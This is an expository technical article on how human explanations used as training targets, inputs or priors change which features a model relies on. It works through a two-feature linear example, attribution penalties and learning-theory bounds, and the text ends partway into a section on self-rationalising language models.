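# Human explanations as training targets, model inputs or priors: which uses change what a model relies on

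## Three uses of human explanations in training, and what it means to rely on a feature

Supervised machine learning fits a model to inputs paired with labels, such as film reviews labeled positive or negative. A label gives the right answer but not the reason for it. People can supply the reason by marking the words or pixels that justify the label (the marked part is called a rationale) or by writing a sentence or two (a free-text explanation). Hase and Bansal's *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) defines human explanations as answers to the question of why an example has its label, which covers both forms.

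People collect human explanations partly because a model can reach the right answers through a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. An explanation points to features that do determine the label, so training on it might shift the model towards relying on them. It might also teach the model only to produce good reasons, without changing its answers. Which of these happens depends largely on how training uses the explanation. The explanation can be a target that the model must output, an input that it reads, or a prior that favours some parameter values over others.

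### One sentence pair, used three ways

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected explanations for natural language inference. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, and the annotator's explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

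Annotators saw the pair and its label, highlighted the words they considered essential (the rationale), and then wrote a reason that reused at least half of those words (the free-text explanation). The underlying data also contain a well-known shortcut. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictory hypotheses, and a model given only the hypothesis gets 67% of the labels right, compared with about a third for guessing among the three labels. So a model could answer "contradiction" for the pair above without the stick affecting its answer.

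With the explanation as target, the model outputs the label and also the sentence about the stick, and training penalises it for departing from the annotator's words. Camburu and colleagues trained one model this way on the combined loss

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the label counts against the explanation. At test time no annotator is present and the model writes a reason of its own.

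When the explanation is an input, the model reads the premise, the hypothesis and the sentence about the stick, and outputs only the label. But an explanation tends to reveal the label it justifies, a problem called label leakage. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on the written explanations alone, without the premise or hypothesis, and it predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the test set. A high score from a model that reads each example's own explanation is therefore weak evidence of better modelling. One way to avoid this problem is to have the model read explanations that people wrote for other examples.

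An explanation used as a prior guides training without being an input or output of the model. Suppose the annotator marked "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". Training can then compute an attribution, a score for each word intended to measure how much that word contributed to the output. It can also add an attribution penalty, which increases the loss whenever attribution falls on unmarked phrases such as "dressed in black" or "walking away". At test time the model takes in only the sentence pair and outputs only the label, as it would if it had been trained without explanations.

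Of the three uses, the prior is the oldest in this line of work. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to highlight the phrases in film reviews that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film. Constraints built from those highlights raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, and for most annotators the highlighting roughly doubled the time per review. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks by penalising the gradient of the output with respect to features that a person had marked as irrelevant. In 2018, e-SNLI supplied written reasons for more than half a million sentence pairs, enough to train models that generate reasons themselves. The field is now called explanation-guided learning. In November 2026, Dembinsky,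 Lucieri and Dengel, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, were still asking whether better agreement with human rationales comes with any change in how a model decides.

### Where the explanation enters the training objective

Hase and Bansal fit all three uses into one formula. Let X be the inputs, Y the labels and θ the model's parameters. Training looks for the parameters that are most probable given the data:

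θ̂ = argmax p(θ|X,Y), with p(θ|X,Y) ∝ p(Y|X,θ) p(θ).

p(Y|X,θ) measures how well a model with parameters θ predicts the labels. The prior, p(θ), is a preference among parameters apart from their fit to the labels. The negative logarithm of the product is the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on θ. Weight decay, a common penalty of this kind, corresponds to a prior that favours small weights.

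For information that is not part of X, the formula needs an extra variable Z:

p(θ|X,Y) ∝ ∫ p(Y|Z,X,θ) p(Z|X) p(θ) dZ.

The integral averages over the possible values of Z, weighting each by its probability given the input. Z could be a retrieved document, a task description, or an explanation.

An explanation used as input takes the place of Z in p(Y|Z,X,θ), so the answer can vary with the explanation every time the model predicts. An explanation used as prior changes p(θ) to p(θ|{e}), where {e} is the set of all the explanations collected. When explanations are used as targets, the model has to fit the labels Y and explanations E together. Their joint probability splits by the chain rule into p(Y|X,θ) · p(E|X,Y,θ), and only the first factor concerns the answers. How much fitting E can affect the answers depends on which parameters the two factors share. In the joint e-SNLI model, they share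 the encoder for the two sentences. The explanation loss never reaches the layers that choose the label, because only the classifier uses those layers and the explanation decoder receives the correct label during training.

The same piece of data can play different roles. Hase and Bansal illustrate this with a regression in which y is normally distributed around θx. For example, if the variance is 1, the prior on θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only observation is x = 1, y = 1, then the most probable θ is 1/2. A teacher who prefers θ = 0 can get exactly that value either by adding a new target, y = −1 at x = 1, or by moving the mean of the prior to −1. Inputs and priors can be equivalent in a similar way. If a binary variable x₂ determines how steeply y rises with x₁, one model can read x₂ as a second input and another can use x₂ to set the slope on x₁, and their predictions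 will agree. Hase and Bansal offer these as simplified illustrations and leave open how far the equivalence extends to neural language models.

### Turning an explanation into a preference over parameters

A model can take a free-text explanation as input or produce one as output, in both cases as raw text. Using an explanation as a prior always requires translating it into a distribution over θ, because the text itself, like the sentence about the stick, contains nothing about θ. Hase and Bansal call this translation an interpretation function and write p(θ|{e}) = I({e}). A person can fix the function in advance or a system can learn it, and the same explanations favour a different model under a different function.

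Highlights in film reviews have had at least two interpretations. The classifier in Zaidan and colleagues gives a document x the score w·x, where w holds one weight per word. For each highlighted phrase in a positive review they made a contrast document v with the phrase deleted, and required that

w·x − w·v ≥ μ,

with the inequality reversed for negative reviews and some slack for noisy highlights. On this reading a highlight means that the classifier should become less sure of its answer, by a margin μ, once the phrase is gone.

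Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, read the same marks as evidence about a process. They assumed an annotator who knows the right θ and highlights accordingly, with personal habits φ, and then chose θ and φ together to maximise the product over all documents of

p(y|x,θ) · p(r|x,y,θ,φ),

where r stands for the highlights. If a word's weight strongly supports the label, the model of the annotator makes a highlight on that word more probable. Training can therefore raise the weights of highlighted words even at some cost in fitting the labels. The habits in φ absorb the rest. An annotator who prefers to end a highlight at a phrase boundary will sweep up some unimportant words, and the model can put those down to habit without giving them weight.

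This is formally a target, since the model predicts r, but it still constrains the answers because the probability of r depends on the same weights that produce the label. In the joint e-SNLI model, the part that writes reasons is not tied to the classifier in this way. Telling whether a target constrains the answers therefore requires checking which parameters are shared.

Explanations used as inputs also need interpreting, but in this case the model learns the interpretation from examples, and it may not learn what the explanation's author meant. In an artificial counting task that Hase and Bansal built, models failed to use explanations that named exactly the two numbers to count.

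Most published methods fit clearly into one of these three uses. In *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) found that the usual method for highlights is a regulariser, which uses them as a prior. It adds a second term to the classification loss, the sum over words of the distance between the human mark and the model's attribution. Multi-task generation uses the explanation as a target, since the model is trained to output it together with the label. Retrieval uses explanations as input, since the model looks up those of training examples and processes them alongside the new case.

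For free-text explanations, Hartmann and Sonntag found that automatic labelling was the dominant approach. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) used a simple parser to convert written reasons into rules. An annotator might justify the label "spouse" by noting that the words "'s husband" stand between two names. The parser turns that reason into a test that can be run on any unlabelled sentence, and an ordinary classifier then trains on the noisy labels that many such rules produce. Users trained classifiers of comparable accuracy 5 to 100 times faster by giving explanations than by labelling alone. Hase and Bansal class the method as a prior because the classifier trains on labels drawn from a distribution that the explanations define, not on the explanations themselves.

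Some methods fall into two classes. A model can learn from human examples to generate an explanation and then condition its answer on that explanation, so that a training target becomes an input at test time. This happens only if the model generates the explanation before the answer. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) isolates the effect of order by training a model on the same rationale and answer in both orders, rationale first and answer first.

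Hartmann and Sonntag found few direct comparisons between these families in their survey. Results also vary within a single family. For example, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) calls the findings on learning from rationales heterogeneous. In a shorter version of their paper with the same title, Hase and Bansal (2022) knew of no gain in task accuracy from using free-text explanations as targets. Nearly all the successes they found on language tasks used explanations as inputs. However, accuracy is only an indirect guide to which features a model uses.

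### What it means to rely on a feature

A model relies on a feature to the extent that its answer changes when that feature alone changes. We can test this on the pair above by rewriting the premise so that the adult's hands are empty, changing nothing else. If the model still answers "contradiction", it did not rely on the stick.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give the formal counterpart in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z now stand for some aspect of the input that should not affect the answer, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, and f relies on Z if this equality fails for any pair of values. In one of their examples, a model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and its prediction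 changes when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". Whether that is a fault depends on the model's purpose, and Veitch and colleagues leave the judgement to the analyst. A human explanation is one way to pass that judgement on to the training process.

Reliance in this sense differs from accuracy, since a model that relies on a shortcut can answer correctly for as long as the shortcut predicts the answer. It also differs from two properties of explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*: plausibility, which is agreement with what people consider a good reason, and faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model's answer in fact depends on. Training a text generator on human explanations tends to make its explanations plausible but does not guarantee that they are faithful. People cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation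 because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they would not need the explanation if they already understood how the model reached its answer.

Researchers therefore measure faithfulness by proxy, for instance by erasing the words an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the answer changes. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their results can vary across tasks and models.

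Even a perfectly faithful explanation can describe a model that relies on the wrong thing. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) improved faithfulness by training language models to disclose the influence of a user's suggestion, without trying to reduce that influence. They took a model's own responses to questions that included a suggestion, kept the reasoning and the answer even when the suggestion had influenced the answer, and replaced only a closing line about which information the answer depended on. After training on the corrected lines, one model's balanced accuracy at reporting this dependence rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where 0.50 is chance.

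### Tests of reliance

To obtain the corrected lines, Zhou and colleagues tested directly whether the model's answer depended on the suggestion. They posed the question once with the suggestion and four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present and in at most one of the four runs without it. The test ignored whether the answer was correct. Agreement with the suggestion was not enough, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test misses information that only reinforces an answer the model would give anyway. Similarly, if either of two features is enough to produce the answer, a tester who removes them one at a time can wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

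The same idea works on a whole test set. Ross and colleagues joined a small set of flower measurements to a set of breast cancer measurements, so that either group of features could predict the label. Their network scored 92% on average. It scored 81% when they removed the four flower features from the test set, so it depended on those features. A drop like this can overstate reliance somewhat, because an input with missing features is also unlike the training data.

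A shifted test avoids that problem by keeping the feature but breaking its link with the label. Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade encoded the digit in training but was random in the test set. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digit images. A test set in which the squares still matched the digits would not have revealed the failure.

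A shifted test measures how much reliance on a feature harms accuracy, which is related to reliance but not the same quantity. Veitch and colleagues worked out when the two correspond. If the test data differ from the training data only in the non-causal link between Z and the label, the best invariant predictor on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on the test data, under conditions that depend on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Outside those conditions, a model can stop depending on a shortcut and gain little accuracy.

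Dembinsky and colleagues use both a shifted test and images that isolate one kind of evidence. Their images show items of clothing pasted onto photographs, with a planted cue, such as a coloured square, that matches the type of clothing in up to 95% of training images but only at the chance rate of 10% in the shifted test. They also measure each model's accuracy on images containing only the clothing and subtract its accuracy on images containing only the cue. This comparison is slightly uneven across training methods, because one method trains on clothing-only images, so its models have already seen the kind of image used in half of the measurement.

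## What each use can change in principle: a classifier with two features

A classifier with two input features is small enough to solve by hand, and it shows clearly how the three uses differ. Let the features x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, and let the label y equal x₁, so that x₁ is the causal feature. x₂ is a shortcut because it always equals x₁ in the training data but has no fixed relationship to the label elsewhere.

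The model is linear, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its answer is the sign of f. In training both features equal y, so f = (w₁ + w₂)y, and the squared error on every example is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Any two weights that sum to 1 fit the labels perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2). More training data would not rule out any of these pairs, because each new example gives the same equation.

The choice between these models therefore has to depend on something other than the labels. Ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty μ(w₁² + w₂²) on large weights, gives the equal split. With μ = 0.01, both weights are 1/(2 + μ), or about 0.498. Gradient descent from zero also gives an equal split without the penalty, because both weights receive identical updates. If x₂ is then flipped in every test example, so that x₂ = −x₁, the output becomes (w₁ − w₂)x₁ = 0 and the model's predictions are no better than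 chance.

Flipping x₂ alone changes the output by 2w₂, here about 1, which measures how much the model relies on the shortcut. Accuracy on the flipped examples is a much cruder measure because it depends only on which weight is larger, jumping from 0% to 100% once w₁ exceeds w₂. A model with w₁ = 0.51 and w₂ = 0.49 gets every flipped example right while relying on the shortcut almost as much as before.

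### A reason as a second output

Suppose an annotator adds a sentence to every training example, either "because x₁ is positive" or "because x₁ is negative". The model gets a second output, v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, trained to match the value of x₁ given in the sentence. Since x₂ always equals x₁ in training, the weights (v₁, v₂) = (0, 1) produce every sentence correctly. The explanation then refers to x₁ but is computed from x₂. If every sentence were "because of x₁", a constant output would match them all.

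If the two outputs have separate parameters, the total loss is

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + (v₁ + v₂ − 1)².

No term contains both a w and a v, so the label weights stay exactly where they were.

Sharing a layer connects the outputs but does not by itself change the result. Let one hidden unit compute h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and let the label output be a·h and the explanation output c·h. The loss is now

(a(b₁ + b₂) − 1)² + (c(b₁ + b₂) − 1)².

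The explanation loss does reach b₁ and b₂, but only through their sum, so it favours neither feature.

Limiting how much information the shared layer can carry makes no difference here either. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) bounds the information that a shared layer carries about each target, summed over all targets, by the layer's capacity plus the redundancy among the targets. If both labels are equally common, the label and the sentence carry the same single bit. A layer with a capacity of one bit can therefore serve both outputs, and that bit can be the value of x₂.

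Training on explanations can change what the model relies on when the explanations vary in a way that the shortcut cannot predict. Suppose the annotator also explains some examples in which x₁ and x₂ differ, and the model trains on those explanations but not on the examples' labels. Fitting the explanations now requires c·b₁ = 1 and c·b₂ = 0, so b₂ must be 0. The label output uses the same hidden unit, so it too can depend only on x₁.

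A second hidden unit removes that constraint. One unit can carry x₁ for the sentence while the other carries (x₁ + x₂)/2 for the label, and both losses are still zero. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, proved a general version for linear regression. If the shared layer has at least as many units as tasks, some optimum gives each task the weights it would have learned alone. For the label in our example, those weights are ½ and ½. Wu and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants one task to influence another has to limit the shared layer's capacity.

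Their result shows that such an optimum exists, not that training will reach it. Weight decay on both layers, for instance, favours networks whose outputs share a unit, because sharing allows smaller weights. With the separating explanations in place, a network that computes the label from x₁ alone needs squared weights totalling about 2.83. One that splits the label equally between the features needs at least 3.16, and one that uses only the shortcut needs 4. Weight decay would therefore shift the label's reliance onto x₁. Without the separating explanations, the network with the smallest total splits both outputs equally between x₁ and x₂, so the label's reliance doesn't change. A target can therefore change reliance, but in this example it takes both informative explanations and some pressure to share units.

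Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) found a case where this happened in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They used reinforcement learning to train simulated agents to pick the odd object out of a group. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the reward by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Agents that also learned to output explanations about one feature, say shape, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

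The explanation output shared a visual encoder and a memory with the part of the agent that chose actions. The training data were also less confounded than the two-feature data. Lampinen and colleagues point out that although the three kinds of uniqueness always coincided, particular colours, shapes and textures appeared in different combinations from one episode to the next. An agent could not work out an object's shape from its colour, so it had to represent shape to explain it. A program generated the explanations and could supply them consistently and in large numbers.

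### A reason as an input

Now let the model read the name of the causal feature along with x₁ and x₂. Write its output as

f = g·x₁ + (1 − g)·x₂,

where g is the weight it gives to the feature that the explanation names. In training x₁ − x₂ = 0, so f = y whatever the value of g, and the derivative of the loss with respect to g is zero. Training leaves g where it found it. A model that already treats the name as an instruction has g = 1 and keeps answering correctly when x₂ flips. One that starts with g = ½ is still guessing.

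*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) set up almost the same situation with two versions of the language model GPT-3. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one case, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could mean either sentiment or topic. The models then labelled 1,200 texts on which the two features disagreed. The examples in the prompt took the place of training data, and no parameters changed.

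In the version trained to follow instructions, an instruction that named the less conventional feature, such as topic or length, raised the share of answers that agreed with that feature by 24.2 percentage points, from 30.5%. In the base version, the share fell by 2.4 points, from 46.9%. The effect on the instruction-trained version also depended on which feature was named. On pairs of sentences, an instruction to go by genre (government text or fiction) raised agreement by 42 points, but an instruction to go by word overlap between the sentences lowered it by 3.8 points.

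When Si and colleagues attached a reason to each example in the prompt, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark," the base version's agreement with the less conventional feature did rise, by 14.3 points. Perhaps a base model can continue a repeated pattern of reason and answer more easily than it can follow an instruction. Both versions are several generations old, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models. But the contrast fits the algebra. When the examples do not reward using the name, its effect depends on what the model learned earlier.

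Training can reward the use of names if it includes tasks in which the features disagree and the name varies, because g then affects the loss and can change. Even this may not be enough, as Hase and Bansal's counting task showed.

An explanation that states the value of x₁, rather than just naming x₁, raises accuracy for a less useful reason. If the model gets a third input, e, equal to the value stated in "because x₁ is positive", all three inputs agree in training, and a small ridge penalty gives each a weight of about ⅓. When x₂ flips, the output is (1 − 1 + 1)/3 = ⅓ times the correct label, so the model answers every flipped example correctly. If the explanation is missing at test time and e is 0, the output is 0 again. The explanation leaves the weights on x₁ and x₂ equal and raises accuracy on flipped examples from chance to 100% by supplying the answer, which is a simple form of label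 leakage.

### A reason as a penalty

For use as a prior, the annotator only needs to mark x₁ as the reason and leave x₂ unmarked. Ross and colleagues' penalty adds the squared gradient on the irrelevant feature to the loss. In a linear model the gradient with respect to x₂ is just w₂, so the loss becomes

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λw₂² + μ(w₁² + w₂²),

where λ sets the strength of the attribution penalty. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

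(w₁ + w₂ − 1) + μw₁ = 0,

(w₁ + w₂ − 1) + (λ + μ)w₂ = 0.

Subtracting one from the other gives μw₁ = (λ + μ)w₂. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.01, w₁ is 101 times w₂, and the solution is w₁ ≈ 0.98 and w₂ ≈ 0.01. Flipping x₂ now changes the output by about 0.02, down from about 1. The model classifies every flipped example correctly by a wide margin.

The ratio of the two weights depends only on λ and μ. Even a weak attribution penalty of λ = 0.01 gives a two-to-one split, 0.66 to 0.33. A weak penalty is enough because every split fits the labels equally well, so moving weight off the shortcut doesn't reduce training accuracy. If x₁ were a noisy measurement and x₂ a clean one, dropping x₂ would make the fit worse, and λ would have to be large enough to outweigh that loss as well.

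The penalty's effect depends entirely on which feature the annotator marks. If the annotator marks x₂ by mistake, the two weights swap, and the model relies almost entirely on the shortcut. The model still fits the training labels just as well, so we can't detect the mistake from that fit.

### Where the penalty fails

This success depends on the model being linear. In a linear model the gradient is the same at every input, so making it small at the training points makes it small everywhere. A neural network has no such restriction. Consider

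f(x) = s(x₂) + 0.01·sin(1000πx₁),

where s is a smooth function that equals 1 at x₂ = 1 and −1 at x₂ = −1, and is flat at both points. The cubic s(x₂) = (3x₂ − x₂³)/2 will do.

At the training points the sine is zero, so f equals the label exactly. The gradient with respect to x₂ is also zero there because s is flat, so the attribution penalty is zero. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 0.01 × 1000π, or about 31.4. Judged by its gradients, the model depends only on x₁. Yet flipping x₂ moves the output by 2, from one label to the other. Changing x₁ can move the output by at most 0.02, and flipping it from 1 to −1 does not move the output at all.

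Apart from the ridge term, the loss is zero for both this function and the ideal model f = x₁. The labels and the attribution penalty therefore don't separate a model that relies wholly on the shortcut from one that ignores it. Similarly, Dembinsky and colleagues found that training image classifiers on rationales changed their explanations more than their behaviour.

The contrived-looking sine wave is needed only to make the attribution point at x₁. The penalty is already zero without it, and a network can easily represent a suitable s. Two ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, are enough to make the shortcut a step that rises between x₂ = −½ and x₂ = ½, where there is no training data, and is flat elsewhere.

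Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, observed a milder version of this in a three-layer network trained on points in a plane. The vertical coordinate was the shortcut, and they penalised the gradient in that direction. Without weight decay, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point, as the penalty requires, but it curved between the points, so the network's answer still depended on the shortcut. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

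Heo and colleagues also analysed the problem for Gaussian processes, a type of model in which a parameter controls how quickly the function can vary. They derived a lower bound on how far the output moves when the shortcut changes, and this bound grows with that parameter even when the gradient on the shortcut is zero at every training point. The remedy is to make the function very smooth, but smoothing applies to all the features, so it also limits what the model can learn from x₁.

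Another remedy is to keep the gradient on x₂ small near the training points as well as at them. If it stays below δ everywhere within a distance ε of a training point, changing that point's x₂ by ε changes the output by at most δε. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) derive a slightly looser bound, δε(1 + ε/2), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* and train models to keep δ small.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on the distance ε. To get from −1 to 1, s has to climb by 2 over a distance of 2, so its slope must reach at least 1 somewhere. If ε is large enough to cover that stretch, the penalty applies to it. If ε is 0.1, the ReLU step goes unpenalized because it is flat within ½ of each training point. Ghitu and colleagues therefore want ε to be moderate or large. Finding the largest gradient in such a region is intractable for complex networks, so they approximate it by random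 sampling, a directed search or an upper bound. Sampling and search can both miss a steep stretch.

Replacing the gradient with a more elaborate attribution does not solve the problem in general. Integrated Gradients, a popular method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. Take the baseline (0, 0) and the function

f(x) = x₁ − ½x₁(x₁ − x₂)².

On the line from the baseline to either training point, x₁ = x₂ and the gradient is 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂, so Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁. But the output is −1 at (1, −1) and 1 at (−1, 1), so the function returns x₂ at all four combinations of feature values.

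SHAP, another common method, can evaluate the model on mixtures of inputs, and would detect this function if the mixtures included (1, −1). But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that both methods share a more general weakness. The theorem concerns how a model responds when one feature changes within a chosen distance of an example. If the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, and the baseline includes inputs beyond that distance, any attribution is compatible with any response. In the worst case, using the attribution to judge whether the model is sensitive to the feature is no better than guessing.

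Bilodeau and colleagues note two exceptions. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients correctly describe the effect of sufficiently small changes. In other cases, they recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary, which tests reliance directly.

### An added label compared with an added explanation

The target seemed to do nothing in the two-feature example and the prior a great deal, yet in Hase and Bansal's regression of y on θx the two were interchangeable. That remains true with any amount of data. With a prior mean of 0, the most probable value of θ is

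θ̂ = Σxy / (Σx² + r),

where r is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. Suppose Σx² = Σxy = 10 and r = 1. The estimate is 10/11, or about 0.91. Now add a copy of a data point with x = 1 and give it the label −10. The numerator falls to 0 and the denominator rises to 12, so the estimate becomes 0. In fact a teacher can obtain any estimate t by choosing the label 12t − 10.

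Changing the prior can do the same. If its mean moves from 0 to m, the estimate becomes (10 + m)/11, so m = −10 also gives 0. The two changes give the same estimate but different certainty. The extra label counts as evidence and reduces the variance of θ to one twelfth of the noise variance, while shifting the prior leaves it at one eleventh.

This works because the added label is a target for the same output that makes the predictions. It adds the term (θ + 10)² to the loss, which training can reduce only by changing θ. If the explanations instead have a separate output with its own parameter v, the added term depends only on v, and training can minimize it without changing θ. In probabilistic terms, the factor for the explanations does not contain θ, so it cancels out of the distribution over θ. In Zaidan and Eisner's model of annotators, the explanations can affect the classifier because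 the two factors share weights.

An explanation can also be turned into an added label. If x₁ is the reason for the label, then flipping x₂ should leave the label unchanged. So take the training input (1, 1), flip its second feature to get (1, −1), and keep the label +1. The combined loss on the original and the copy is

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + (w₁ − w₂ − 1)² = 2(w₁ − 1)² + 2w₂².

The last term is the attribution penalty with λ = 2, so for a linear model, labelling an altered input has the same effect as adding a prior against the shortcut. The minimum is at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

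For nonlinear models, penalizing attributions and training on altered examples constrain the model differently. The function s(x₂) + 0.01·sin(1000πx₁) has no attribution penalty, but on the altered copy it outputs −1 where the label is +1, a squared error of 4. The altered copy tests the model at an input where the shortcut and the causal feature disagree, and a gradient at the original input gives no information about that point.

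Heo and colleagues generalise this idea by training on many perturbed copies in which only the irrelevant features change. Their analysis of a linear case shows that this can fail too. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the label in training, while the one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds random noise to the irrelevant features and averages over the results, the relevant feature gets a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, that weight is one half when there are 10 irrelevant features and one tenth when there are 90. Independent noise largely averages out across the irrelevant features, so the model can still use them to predict the label. Flipping all the irrelevant features together would avoid this problem, but it requires knowing which features move together.

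### What learning theory guarantees

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the use of explanations as priors. Let h be a model from some class H. An explanation functional g(h, x) returns an explanation of the model at input x, such as the gradient of h at x. A constraint set C(x) contains the explanations that a person would accept at x. In the two-feature example, g could be the gradient with respect to x₂ and C(x) the interval from −0.1 to 0.1.

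People can supply constraints for only a limited number of inputs, say k of them, written x′₁ to x′ₖ. A surrogate loss φ(h, x) measures how badly the model violates the constraint at x, and is zero when the model satisfies it. Given n labelled examples as well, training solves

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(h, xᵢ, yᵢ) subject to (1/k) Σ φ(h, x′ⱼ) ≤ τ,

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on the labels and τ is the average violation allowed. The explanations thus work by shrinking H to a smaller class, H_τ, of models whose average violation is at most τ. An attribution penalty with weight λ is the usual approximation to this constrained problem.

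Pukdee and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data. One concerns the explanations. If the average violation is at most τ on the k explained inputs, then on new inputs from the same distribution it is at most τ + εₖ, where

εₖ = 2Rₖ + √(ln(4/δ)/(2k)).

Rₖ is the Rademacher complexity of the possible violations, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs on k points. If φ lies between 0 and 1, the square root is about 0.05 for 1,000 explained inputs and δ = 0.05.

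The other guarantee concerns accuracy. The error rate of the trained model on new inputs satisfies

err(h) ≤ err(h*) + 2Rₙ(H_{τ+εₖ}) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)),

where h* is the most accurate model that meets a slightly stricter constraint, τ − εₖ. Without explanations the bound has the same form, but with the complexity of the whole class H in the middle term and the best model in H as the point of comparison. Explanations help by reducing the middle term. They can also do harm, since a strict or mistaken constraint may exclude every accurate model.

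The reduction can be large. For linear models with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Pukdee and colleagues limit the angle between the model's weights and a reference set of weights to at most τ. In high dimensions, this multiplies the complexity bound by about sin τ. In 1,000 dimensions, a limit of 0.1 radians shrinks the bound to about a tenth of its usual size. The bound is also proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so getting the same reduction from labels alone would take about 100 times as many labels.

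Both guarantees cover new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, which in the two-feature example contains only (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The function s(x₂) + 0.01·sin(1000πx₁) satisfies the gradient constraint exactly and gives the correct label at both points, and therefore on every new input the guarantees cover. It mislabels (1, −1), but this does not contradict the theorems, because they do not cover inputs where the shortcut and the label disagree.

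The theory and the two-feature example also measure different benefits. Pukdee and colleagues define the goodness of a constraint as the reduction in complexity minus any loss in the best achievable accuracy. As the number of labels grows, the complexities of the constrained and unconstrained classes both go to zero, so the benefit disappears or becomes negative. On this account, explanations substitute for labels and are most useful when labels are scarce. In the two-feature data, no number of labels would determine whether to use x₁ or x₂. The explanation adds information that the labels lack, but it helps only under a shifted distribution, which the bound does not cover.

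A guarantee about reliance needs a further assumption about either the models or the inputs. Linear models meet this requirement automatically because their gradient is the same everywhere, so a constraint that holds at one input holds at all of them, including (1, −1). For two-layer ReLU networks, Pukdee and colleagues prove a comparable reduction in complexity under two conditions. The network's gradient must stay close to a reference network's gradient almost everywhere, and the inputs must have positive probability in every region that the networks' gradients create. A normal distribution over the whole input space meets the second condition, but the two-feature training data do not. No input falls between −½ and ½, so the ReLU step can rise there.

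Even the guarantee about explanations assumes that "satisfying the constraint" means something at inputs nobody has explained. In the two-feature example it does, because x₂ is irrelevant for every input. But which words in a sentence are irrelevant, or which pixels in an image are background, changes from one example to the next. Pukdee and colleagues point out that if the constraints at different inputs are unrelated, one can still define φ as zero wherever there is no annotation. The bound on new inputs then holds automatically and implies nothing about the model's explanations for them. A more informative guarantee requires assuming that a fairly simple rule connects inputs to their constraints, and a more complex rule takes more explained examples to learn.

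## Explanations written after the answer: natural language inference and commonsense questions

In the two-feature example, training a model to output explanations changed what its answers relied on only if the explanations carried information that the shortcut lacked and something pushed the answer and explanation outputs to share units. Experiments on self-rationalising language models, which output a label and a free-text explanation as one piece of text, show how far this happens in practice.

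A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the input and the tokens already written. If the model writes the label first and always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), the explanation cannot influence the answer at test time. Training on explanations can then affect the answers only by changing the model's weights. The classifier in the joint e-SNLI model had layers of its own, but a self-rationalising language model uses the same weights for labels and explanations, so the explanation loss can change all the weights that produce the label.

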